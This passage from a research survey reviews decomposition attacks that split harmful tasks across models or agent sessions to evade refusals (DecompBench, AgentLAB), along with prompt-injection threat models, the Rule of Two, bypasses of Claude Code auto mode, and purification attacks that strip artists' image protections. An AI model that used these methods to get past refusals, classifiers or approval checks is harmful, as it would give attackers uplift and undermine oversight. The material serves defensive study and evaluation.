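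Evidence from a related attack suggests that AI scoring can miss serious mistakes. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that trains an open-weight model on a guarded model's harmless answers beforehand, so that it no longer needs to consult the guarded model. On chemistry tasks, the attack recovered about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted leading one. To check their scoring, they planted mistakes in good answers. A common method that counts expected keywords caught 10.5% of the mistakes, and an AI judge that compared answers part by part caught 50.9%. The keyword method also gave a gain of about 60% for the attack, compared with 40% from the more careful judge.

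An error of that kind could easily produce a gain like Mixtral's six points, but it is much less likely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%. The image results also provide some independent support, because Jones and colleagues labelled the images by eye, in shuffled order and without knowing which method produced each one. The combination clearly beat either model alone in all three sets of images.

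Brown and colleagues raise a different objection, that later strong models don't refuse the example tasks in Jones and colleagues' paper. In the original experiments, where the requests made their purpose plain, Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet refused nearly all of the hacking and flawed-code tasks. So combining models overcame a real refusal in 2024, but it would be unnecessary against a model that complies. Jones and colleagues also made only weak attempts at jailbreaking, and they suspect that better ones would have worked on some tasks. Their results show that splitting a task between models can work, but not that it was the attacker's best option.

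### Measuring uplift and detection together

An attacker may also be able to get the answer somewhere else. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and unrestricted open-weight models were enough to solve most existing safety tests. To allow for this, they measure uplift on a set of tasks *T* as a difference between two success rates:

Δ(*T*) = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

Here *r*(attack) is the attacker's success rate with the strong model's help, and *r*(weak) is the weak model's success rate when asked directly. This is a form of marginal risk, which the section on safety evaluations covers.

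Uplift alone does not show how dangerous an attack is, since a provider may catch the attacker first. Brown and colleagues wanted tasks that could measure both uplift and the chance of detection, but few existing tests could do that. Some were too easy to show uplift, and others contained questions that models with safeguards answered freely, so an attacker had no refusal to evade. Weak models had to get the new questions wrong, safety-trained models had to refuse them, and strong models willing to answer had to be able to solve them. An AI model generated thousands of candidates, and about 1% met all three conditions, leaving 50 questions in biology. The same process produced 15 in cybersecurity.

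On the biology questions, splitting gave substantial uplift, and it roughly matched or beat the best jailbreaks against the models that refused most. Brown and colleagues also checked whether the gain came merely from making the strong model think more. That is unlikely, because splitting lowered accuracy on questions the strong model was willing to answer.

The test questions are only those that weak models fail and guarded models refuse, so the results show what splitting a task can do where such a gap exists, but not how common the gap is. The answers treated as correct are those on which several strong models agreed, so an attacker who reproduces a mistake those models share counts as successful.

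Uplift also depends on the attacker's own model. When Brown and colleagues replaced their small weak model with much larger open-weight ones, the uplift was generally smaller, and for one pair it was zero. Some of these larger models refused direct questions, which lowered *r*(weak) and made the uplift look bigger. An attacker who removed those refusals would gain less from the guarded model than the measured uplift.

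To measure detection, they gave single requests to Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and only 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless requests in this test were pieces of questions that models answer freely on similarly hazardous subjects, so they were harder to distinguish from attacks than everyday conversation would be. But a real service handles far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. Monitors that look at a user's earlier requests did better, as the section on detection explains.

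Anyone who builds such a test faces the same classifier problem, because a split task counts as a decomposition attack only if its parts look ordinary. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a test of agents covered in the next section, checks this by showing each part separately to three safety classifiers.

### Why the cybersecurity gains were modest

On the cybersecurity questions, Brown and colleagues found only modest uplift. They attribute this partly to refusals, since the strong models refused far fewer cybersecurity questions than biology ones. That explains why splitting the questions added little over asking them directly, but it doesn't fully explain the low uplift. They define uplift by comparing the attack's score with the weak model's, which does not depend on what the strong model refuses. The small sample may matter more, since each of the 15 questions is worth almost seven percentage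 points. Low uplift also gives a developer little reassurance if it is low because the strong model was already answering the questions.

*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) later used many more cybersecurity tasks and checked the results automatically by running them. It selected tasks that a strong model solved when asked directly but refused under an added safety policy, and that a weaker coordinating model failed with the same scaffold and no help. The coordinator then attempted these tasks while consulting the strong model under that policy. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to consult, Gemma-4-31B solved 8 of 14 such tasks from hacking competitions and 3 of 9 involving flaws in real software. Weaker coordinators gained little or nothing. Gemma-4-12B solved 2 of 21 competition tasks and 2 of 15 real-software tasks, and Muse-Glimmer-30B solved none of its 22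 real-software tasks.

The results were checked automatically, so they don't rely on AI judges, and better tools can't explain the gain because the scaffold stayed the same. But the researchers had added the policy that caused the refusals. By design, the strong model had already solved every one of these tasks without that policy, so an attacker facing only the provider's own safeguards could have asked the model directly.

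Luck may also account for some of the successes. A task qualified if the coordinator failed it three times without help. The coordinator then got up to three more attempts with help. A coordinator with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail the first three about half the time, and would then have nearly an even chance of succeeding at least once in the next three without help. Repeating the unaided attempts on the selected tasks would show how much of the gain came from consulting the strong model.

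## Agents whose permitted actions add up to harm

An attacker who splits a question across several chats still has to put the replies together. When the attacker uses an agent, much of that assembly can happen inside the systems the agent operates. The agent writes a file, changes a database record or sends a message, and the result remains when the next request arrives, even if that request comes in a new conversation or from another account. The harm may then be a change to those systems, such as a falsified payroll record, rather than an answer to a question.

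*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists three ways in which securing an agent differs from securing a chatbot. An agent acts with delegated authority, so a bad output can become an email, a payment or a change to a company's software. It also keeps memories, partial plans and tool results from one step to the next, and it works with material that outsiders may have written. The first two differences matter most when the attacker is the agent's own user, while the third can let people without an account attack the agent.

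OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorised to do there.

### DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (June 2026, since revised), by three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests what a malicious user can do in a simulated company with a database, file storage, code repositories and a chat system. The paper introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in this setting.

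The researchers first listed 335 capabilities of the company's software, such as querying a database, posting a message or modifying a file. None is harmful in itself. Chaining capabilities at random gives incoherent tasks, so the researchers wrote 101 attack templates by hand. Each template has a goal, a target and a dependency graph, in which the points are steps and an arrow means that one step needs something another step produces. Software filled in the steps with suitable capabilities, a language model rejected implausible results, and the researchers checked the finished tasks. They set four criteria:

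- The whole task is harmful.
- It takes several dependent steps, so no single action completes it.
- Each part looks harmless in isolation, and together the parts complete the task.
- A weak model without safeguards cannot do the whole task.

The third criterion is difficult to meet, because a neutral capability can stop being neutral once it has a specific target. For example, the routine ability to add a row to a table can be used to add a backdated row to an audit log. A language model split each task into three to nine smaller requests, 1,522 in all. Three safety classifiers, given each request on its own, labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of them harmless. Each classifier still flagged between 41 and 53 requests. If each flagged request came from a different task, about a fifth of the tasks could contain a request that fails the criterion.

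Each agent attempted every task both as a single request and as a series of smaller requests given one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation after each smaller request to imitate an attacker who keeps changing accounts, so only the changes already made in the simulated company carried over from one step to the next.

The scoring relied mainly on those changes. For each task, the researchers set conditions, such as a particular row in a database or an uploaded file, and an attack fully succeeded only if it met all of them. Fixed rules checked about 75% of the conditions. An AI judge helped check the rest, such as whether a forged document was plausible, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample of 150. This scoring gives firmer evidence than an AI judge's opinion of a written answer, which much of the research on split questions relies on.

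### Refusals and completed attacks

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent refused and the percentage it fully completed.

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
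| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. Their rate of full success rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Refusals fell even though a split task counted as refused if the agent declined any one of its parts, which gave it about six chances to refuse.

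The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small open-weight model that refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks. Its success rate still doubled when tasks were split, from 15.7% to 32.0%, and fewer refusals cannot explain all of the increase. Of the tasks it did not refuse, it completed about 21% of the whole ones and about 33% of the split ones. The two sets of tasks are not quite the same, but the difference suggests that splitting also made the work easier, as it did for Mistral 7B in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

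Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split attacks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6-sol completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini. The larger models refused more often, which accounts for about a third of the gap between the two Claude models and a little over half of the gap between the OpenAI models. After reading the agents' records, the researchers attribute the larger models' failures to overthinking.

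*Hidden in Plain Sight* also compares DecompBench with MT-AgentRisk, which borrows tasks from other benchmarks and spreads them over several turns. Three agents tested on both refused 7.4% to 24.4% of the split tasks in MT-AgentRisk but only 1.8% to 6.2% of those in DecompBench. The individual parts of borrowed tasks may show more signs of harm. If so, a test built from them would overstate how effective refusals are.

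### Why some split attacks failed

Refusals accounted for only 2.8% to 32.1% of the split tasks that fell short of full success, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent tried but did not finish. It might misuse a service's commands, fail to find the right table or produce an unconvincing forgery.

A company could suffer most of the harm from an attack that the benchmark counts as unsuccessful. GPT-5-mini fully completed 68% of the split tasks but met 87% of all the conditions, and in 57% of its failures the first mistake came in the last third of the steps.

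Some of the execution failures may also reflect caution. The category covers every task that the agent neither completed nor explicitly refused, so it would include cases where the agent became suspicious and quietly did less than it was asked. None of the eight listed causes of failure covers this possibility.

Like Brown and colleagues, the researchers checked that a weak model could not do the work unaided. They gave the whole tasks to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with its refusals removed. It never refused, but it completed none of the tasks and met only 5.9% of the conditions.

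This control rules out only a very weak alternative. GLM-5.3, which completed more than half of the split tasks, is also open-weight, so an attacker could run a copy with its refusals removed. The researchers did not test such a copy. Their results show that splitting gets past refusals, but not how much more a guarded agent helps an attacker than the best unguarded model would. The researchers also did not give the split tasks to the weak Llama model, which would have shown whether splitting alone made the tasks easy enough for it to complete.

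One model did all the splitting by one method, so the success rates could be higher or lower with another model or method. Audit tampering and financial crime make up 47% of the tasks but only 22 of the 101 templates, so a few designs strongly influence the averages. All the tasks are in English and set in one simulated workplace. The researchers leave defences to later work, so their figures apply to a company where nobody monitors the logs.

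### AgentLAB

Four months earlier, *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. It covers five kinds of long attack. The closest to a decomposition attack is tool chaining, in which the user leads the agent through tool calls that each look harmless. In intent hijacking, the user persuades the agent over several turns to carry out the harmful task itself. In the other three, outsiders plant text in material that the agent reads.

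Tool chaining succeeded in 73.3% to 96.3% of cases, depending on the model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted most of the other attacks. Persuasion worked on it 27.2% of the time and planted tasks never did, yet it completed 73.3% of the chains. (The paper's overall figure of 69.9% for GPT-5.1 seems to be a slip, since the five rates given for that model average 60.2%.)

These success rates are higher than those in DecompBench, but AgentLAB's automated attacker had the advantage of being able to read each response and revise its next request, for up to 20 turns in tool chaining. Most chains succeeded even though the agent could see the earlier turns. Clearing the conversation, as DecompBench did, is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that agents miss these attacks.

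Jiang and colleagues also tried two simple defences against the malicious user. A safety reminder in the agent's instructions cut successful persuasion of Claude from 27.2% to 6.9%, but cut tool chaining only from 73.3% to 57.9%. The classifier Llama Guard barely reduced persuasion, but it lowered tool chaining to between 46.7% and 66.5% across the six models. It must have flagged many requests in these chains, whereas it passed nearly all of the requests in DecompBench as harmless.

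### The lethal trifecta

Outsiders can attack an agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. Language models follow instructions they find in text and cannot reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from a stranger's. An attacker can therefore cause harm by combining permissions that an honest owner granted.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the most familiar such combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email assistant may have all three, since it can read its owner's inbox, receive messages from anyone and send messages itself. In the capability closure model, this is a minimal unsafe set, because removing any one of the three permissions prevents the theft of private data.

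This rule lets the defender stop an attack without recognising it. Willison distrusts filters whose makers say they catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) describes a supporting study in which fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the twelve had found attack success rates near zero.

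A company can remove one of the three permissions from its own product, but users also combine permissions themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, encourages them to mix tools from different sources. No toolmaker is then responsible for the whole set, much as nobody in Massachusetts was responsible for both the hospital data and the voter list.

### The Agents Rule of Two

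The trifecta covers only data theft, but an injected instruction could also make an agent delete files or spend money without revealing any secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to these cases. Its name comes partly from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025, in *Chromium Docs*) explains that the guideline tells programmers not to combine untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

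Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state, for example by altering a file or making a booking, or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them. Meta gives three hypothetical examples:

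| Agent | What it can do freely | What its developers restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the web and use the customer's private details | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent cannot visit web addresses it made up |
| Web researcher | Read the web, fill in forms and send requests | The browser has no saved logins, and the agent sees little private data |
| Internal coding agent | Use production systems and change them | The agent reads only material that has passed a filter based on who wrote it |

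An agent may also change its permissions partway through a session. For example, it could read the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal records.

Every restriction takes away something useful. The travel assistant has to keep interrupting its customer, and the web researcher cannot use a site that requires the customer's login. Meta concedes that its rule suits some sought-after uses poorly, such as background work where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people underestimate how much the trifecta limits what agents can do. His examples of private data include customer records and invoices, and those of untrusted input include customer emails. An agent that answers customers' questions about their invoices would have all three permissions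 from the start.

### What the rules miss

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to one can change only things like a test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule consistent, but someone still has to decide which systems matter, and the rule doesn't protect systems they overlook.

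The rule also counts permissions only within a session, but an agent's files and memories can last much longer. Text from a stranger may enter the agent's memory in one session and influence the agent in a later one that seems to involve only trusted material. AgentLAB's attacks on agents' memories succeeded in 34.6% to 67.3% of cases. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) recommends that the system mark sensitive data when the agent reads it, track that data, and block any tool call that would send it to an unauthorised destination.

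Even that would not stop every kind of manipulation. The same paper points out that an agent has to read outside material to make decisions, and that false or slanted content can sway it without containing a command. An agent can harm its owner with bad advice even if it has no private data and no way to send anything out. Meta says its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers.

Neither rule addresses the attacker in DecompBench, who is the person giving the agent its instructions. An agent that takes requests only from employees and reads only company records could satisfy the Rule of Two and still be able to access and change sensitive systems. That access is enough for a dishonest employee to falsify an audit log. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two is not sufficient against other threats, including uplift to attackers and excessive privileges.

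### Adoption and revision in 2026

Several providers have focused on limiting an agent's ability to send data out, which Willison considers the easiest of the three permissions to restrict without making the agent much less useful. Willison (2026) welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June, because it limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Injected instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's head of security said that the mode sacrifices some functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against someone determined to steal data.

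Restricting the routes by which data can leave works only if the developer finds all of them. Anthropic had limited the web addresses that its Claude chatbot could open, but an exception allowed the researcher Ayush Paul to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception. Willison also records leaks from Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, both through channels that the products allowed by default.

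The Rule of Two relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties, and that safeguard looks weak. Anthropic reported that only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused the one clearly dangerous command among the actions that its programming agent, Claude Code, asked them to approve. Anthropic says that auto mode, which replaces most of these approvals with an automated check, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In August, the company made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans.

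Anthropic also commissioned a test of auto mode against prompt injection, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. An Anthropic employee wrote that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", but auto mode can leave an agent with all three permissions. It relies on recognising harmful actions, which Willison's rule was meant to make unnecessary. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If those scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be consistent with about 4% of similar scenarios being vulnerable, and would be weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

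Such an attack appeared the same month. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past the check. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, by Crosley, reports that the attack succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but these successes show that the commissioned test had missed a weakness.

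Meta's own personal agent, Muse, also relies on an automated check. Meta (2026) describes an assistant that can remember friends' dietary restrictions and send them invitations, so it needs both private data and a way to communicate. A separate agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse never sees the owner's real credentials and cannot override the Sentinel. The Sentinel's approval resembles the Rule of Two's exception for "another reliable means of validation". Separating the two agents prevents Muse from bypassing the check, but the Sentinel still has to recognise harmful messages that look ordinary.

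## Image protections removed by general-purpose restoration tools

A company can put a check like Meta's Sentinel between its agent and the internet, but an artist who posts a painting online can't control what people do with it, so any protection has to be in the image itself. Researchers have built tools that protect images by changing them faintly, and other researchers have built specialist attacks to remove these protections. By 2026, ordinary image models could remove many of them, often better than the specialist attacks.

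### What the protections are for

A protective perturbation is a faint change to an image that is meant to stop AI systems from copying, editing or training on it. The best-known tools guard against style mimicry, in which someone trains an image generator on an artist's work to produce new pictures in the same style. The team behind one of these tools, the University of Chicago's Glaze, says a treated charcoal portrait may look unchanged to people but resemble a modern abstract painting to a model, so a generator trained on it learns the wrong style. According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded Glaze and a companion tool, Nightshade, almost nine million times.

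Other perturbations protect faces. UnGANable, for example, is meant to stop software from reconstructing a person's face accurately enough to manipulate it. Invisible watermarks help people trace misuse rather than prevent it. They can show that an AI system generated an image, or that someone trained a model on marked pictures without permission.

Photographers remove noise from pictures every day, so a provider has little reason to refuse a request to restore an image. Someone can compose an attack from two ordinary steps by restoring a protected portrait and then editing it. The restoration harms nobody by itself, but it can allow an edit that the protection, if it worked, would have blocked.

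### Why restoration removes the signal

Perturbations work because AI models respond to pixel patterns that people barely notice. A restoration model has learned from many clean images what pictures normally look like. It rebuilds the visible content, such as a face or a brushstroke, but mostly removes the faint pattern because clean images don't contain it. Many of these models also compress the picture before rebuilding it, which discards more fine detail.

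Purification processes an image so that its perturbation no longer works. It began as a defence against attackers who add a slight perturbation to an image to make a classifier mistake one object for another. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed cleaning every image before it reaches the classifier. Their method, DiffPure, adds random noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to turn noise into images.

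Suppose *p*ₜ describes clean pictures after an amount *t* of added noise, and *q*ₜ describes tampered pictures after the same amount. Nie and colleagues prove that

∂*D*(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ)/∂*t* ≤ 0

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Adding noise therefore never increases the difference between clean and tampered pictures, and in practice it gradually drowns out the perturbation. Too much noise also destroys the content, so the method has to add enough to hide the perturbation but not the subject of the picture.

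The protection an artist adds to an image and an attack on a classifier are both small changes designed to mislead a model, so a tool that removes one can also remove the other.

### Simple tools against artists' protections

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the protections Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, processed 18 protected works by each with simple existing tools, and trained an image generator on the results. The generator then made ten pictures in each artist's style. Five people compared each picture with one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected work, judging both quality and style.

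The success rate was the share of judgements that favoured the picture made from protected work. A rate of 50% would mean the protection made no difference, and a rate near zero would mean it worked. The best simple method had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three protections.

Glaze often failed even when nobody tried to remove it. People preferred about 30% of the pictures made from work with its Glaze protection intact, whereas the Glaze team's evaluation had implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small variations in the training software. They used a standard program that wasn't designed to defeat Glaze, and an artist can't control which program a copyist uses.

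The Glaze team had objected that an earlier purification method worked mainly on famous historical artists, whose styles the generator already knew. That familiarity doesn't explain these results, because the best method scored 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. The judges were online crowd workers because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people are potential customers. That is reasonable if the concern is lost sales, but artists might have noticed differences in style that the crowd workers missed.

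### One method against several protections

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, went further by using one general method against six protections in eight case studies. They gave protected pictures to ordinary models that redraw an image according to a written instruction. They didn't adapt the models to any protection or use knowledge of how it worked. Four of the case studies tested protections directly, with these results for the open model that the researchers considered best in each case:

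| Protection | Purpose | What the researchers measured | Protected image | After restoration | Best older method in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Prevent face manipulation | Faces reconstructed accurately | 0% | 77.8% | 63.2% |
| PRC | Identify AI-generated images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% | 28.0% |
| VINE | Mark existing images | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
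| SIREN | Trace images used in training | Generated images traced | 100% | 1.6% | 10.1% |

Attackers want a high figure in the first row and a low figure in the others. The researchers had discarded the pictures UnGANable failed to protect, so its initial 0% does not mean that it protects every picture. It was already fragile, since simple blurring defeated it 63.2% of the time.

The older method did almost as well against PRC's watermark, but it distorted the pictures much more. When the researchers gave a commercial model some of the pictures whose watermarks had survived, the combined detection rate fell to 6.0%. They spent about $73 on commercial image editing over the whole project.

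These figures come from the best of eight short instructions for each protection. On UnGANable, the success rate ranged from 63% to 78% across instructions, so choosing the best one helped but was not essential. Someone removing a watermark may find it harder to choose, because without the detector they can't tell which attempt worked. Newer and larger models generally removed more than the oldest one tested, which is a reason to repeat such tests after new model releases.

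### Comparisons with specialist attacks

In the other four case studies, Pleimling and colleagues compared their general-purpose method with attacks built specifically to remove image protections. One of these attacks, INSIGHT, uses a photograph of each protected picture as a guide to what people see. The researchers cleaned 19 Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings with each method, trained a generator on the results and asked a classifier to identify the style of the generated pictures. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three answers for 74.6% of the pictures after the general-purpose method, 48.2% after INSIGHT and 1.3% when the protection stayed in place. Even after the general-purpose method, Van Gogh was the classifier's first answer for only 4.1% of the pictures.

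The next two comparisons tested the commercial model against the best simple method from Hönig and colleagues and against LightShed, which learns to recognise a protection from pairs of protected and unprotected pictures. Human judges, fifteen in one study and six in the other, compared pictures of cats from generators trained on Mist-protected images that had been cleaned by each method. In 87% to 100% of pairs, they said the picture from the generator trained on the commercial model's cleaned images fitted the description better than the rival's.

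The judges also preferred the commercial model's results to pictures made from unprotected images in more than 80% of pairs, which suggests the model was improving the images as well as removing the protection. Mist is meant to prevent copying of an artist's style, and a more convincing picture of a cat isn't necessarily a closer copy of that style. The study also found no statistically significant difference between pictures made from clean images and those made with Mist's protection still in place. It therefore supports the claim that the commercial model gives a copyist better-looking material than the specialist tools do, but provides little evidence about whether removing Mist made the difference.

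The last comparison was less favourable to the general-purpose method. It tested the commercial model and UnMarker, a specialist attack on watermarks, against a watermark called Tree-Ring. A detector still found the watermark in 95.6% of images after one version of UnMarker and 68.1% after the commercial model. When the researchers also cropped the images, detection fell to 18% for UnMarker and 56% for the commercial model. The specialist attack therefore did better when combined with cropping, which any attacker could do, contrary to the claim in the paper's summary that the general method outperforms existing specialist attacks.

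### Two attempts to anticipate the attack

A defender who knows about restoration can try to design a perturbation that survives it. Pleimling and colleagues tried this for UnGANable and SIREN by including a restoration model in the process that creates the perturbation, so that each adjustment accounted for the model's effect.

Redesigning UnGANable and SIREN to withstand restoration didn't work. Restoration still defeated the redesigned UnGANable on 83% of the 17 pictures tested, and it reduced detection of the redesigned SIREN from 99% to zero. The calculation that normally strengthens the perturbation stopped making progress early on. These results show that the most obvious repair fails for at least two quite different protections. They don't prove that a robust protection is impossible, and the UnGANable test was small.

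### When the attacker uses a different model

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that protecting a picture is difficult partly because the defender designs a perturbation to mislead a particular model, but whoever downloads the picture can use another. If that second model is a classifier, the perturbation may have no effect on it. If it is an image generator, it can remove the protection, because it rebuilds the picture and may leave the perturbation out. The attacker can take the cleaned picture back to the original model and edit it as often as they like.

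The researchers tested six protections on 2,100 editing tasks. They made their stronger purifier by training an existing model for a few hours on about 2,000 public images, and it had not seen any protected pictures. They compared edits of the protected pictures with edits of the clean originals using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike.

Purification reduced this distance by 48% to 73%, depending on the protection and the version of the editor. For the AdvPaint protection, it fell from 78.8 to 21.1. Unprotected pictures that went through the same purifier scored 19.3, so most of the remaining distance seems to come from the purifier itself. In a separate test of style copying with works by three artists, a classifier recognised the intended style in 0.7% of pictures generated from Mist-protected works. This rose to 99.3% when the protected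 works were purified first, compared with 99.7% for works that had never been protected.

Protections designed for a newer editor were still vulnerable to purification. The researchers adapted three of the protections to the new model, and each disrupted its edits. A purifier based on a different model then reduced the Fréchet distance by 52% to 58%.

Five widely used editing products also edited protected pictures about as well as clean ones, without any separate purification. Zhao and colleagues support this with example images rather than success rates, so the evidence is weaker than their main experiment. If the result holds more generally, an ordinary customer could defeat a protection without knowing it was there, and a provider looking for deliberate removal attempts would find none in that customer's account.

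### The case for imperfect protection

The Glaze team confirmed that the attack by Hönig and colleagues had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 to resist it. They point out that purification removes some of the original art along with the protection. Pictures with smooth, flat colours are more vulnerable to purification, while faces and heavily textured works lose more detail.

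They reject the view, which they attribute to Hönig and colleagues, that imperfect protection is worse than none. Anti-virus software, firewalls and spam filters are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Mist's developers similarly say that their second version may make an attack harder for a motivated professional, might help against someone who isn't trying hard, and is "certainly better than nothing".

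Whether that is true for an artist depends partly on what they would do without the tool. Someone who would post their work anyway loses some image quality and gains whatever protection the tool provides. Someone who posts only because they trust the tool may end up worse off, which is the danger that Hönig and colleagues emphasise. The tools they studied don't let artists check how well their own style is protected, which strengthens the warning.

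The claim about effort is also less reassuring than it sounds, because removing a protection doesn't appear to take longer than adding it, though the hardware may differ. Mist's developers say it takes about five minutes to protect one picture with a graphics card, or an hour without one. Zhao and colleagues' purifier takes about a minute per picture on a single graphics card. Mist may still stop a casual copyist who uses the model it was designed to counter, as the 0.7% figure suggests, but one who happens to use another model may not need any extra effort.

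### Signals that survive better

Some signals withstand restoration better than others. VINE puts its watermark mainly in an image's low frequencies, which are its broad, gradual variations. Restoration models tend to preserve these because they are part of what people see. This may explain why 87.8% of VINE's watermarks survived while SIREN's tracing signal almost disappeared. Tree-Ring also uses low frequencies, and more than half of its watermarks survived the commercial model.

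VINE had another weakness. Its signal was concentrated near the edges of the picture, so a very slight crop reduced detection to 6.6%. Pleimling and colleagues regard this as a flaw in VINE's design and still consider low-frequency signals promising. A better design would have to spread the signal across the picture without making it visible.

*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) made progress with a different approach, which targets the attention that recent editors use to copy details from particular parts of a source picture. Its perturbation spreads that attention out, making the right details harder to pick up. The editor it was designed for completed 81% of the requested edits on unprotected pictures and 3.3% on protected ones. The protection also worked on four related models, where 1.3% to 6.0% of edits succeeded. A version designed for two different editors at once kept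 the success rate below 8% on both.

These results show that a protection can cover more than one model if its designers plan for them, but ordinary image processing remains a problem. After compression and resizing meant to imitate a social network, edits succeeded 55% as often as on unprotected pictures, even with a version of VETO designed to withstand such changes. Grebe and colleagues describe purification as "substantially more challenging" than this kind of processing.

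### One chance to protect a published image

Anti-virus software can be updated to stop new attacks because the owner still controls the computer, but an artist can't update a picture on someone else's disk. If restoration tools improve after the picture is published, anyone who downloaded it can try the new tools on the old protection. Pleimling and colleagues therefore say that the defender has only one chance to protect the picture.

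The Glaze team expects artists to "re-glaze their images as needed". This can help protect new work, and old pictures when copyists find only the updated version. It does not protect copies that people have already saved, and Hönig and colleagues note that internet archives may also keep the earlier version. Older works with weak or no protection also make it much easier to copy the artist's style. The Glaze team acknowledges that a future method could expose art the tool had previously protected, and presents Glaze as a way to help artists while slower legal and regulatory efforts take effect.

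The problem is probably worse for people in photographs than for working artists. A copyist usually needs several examples of a style, and an artist can protect new works with better tools as the style develops. A single old portrait may be enough to put someone's face into a fabricated scene, and stronger protection on later photographs won't change that. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining perturbations with records of each image's origin and enforcement by the platforms that host or edit images. Platforms can update these measures after an image is published, but they can't enforce them on a private copy of an open-weight model.

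### Testing against ordinary products

Researchers have usually tested a new protection against the removal methods known in their field before releasing it. Hönig and colleagues found that small changes to those methods could defeat protections that their makers had reported as robust. Pleimling and colleagues propose a requirement to test every new protection against general-purpose image models. Researchers who build a specialist attack should also compare it with these models, since otherwise they can't show that the specialist work was necessary.

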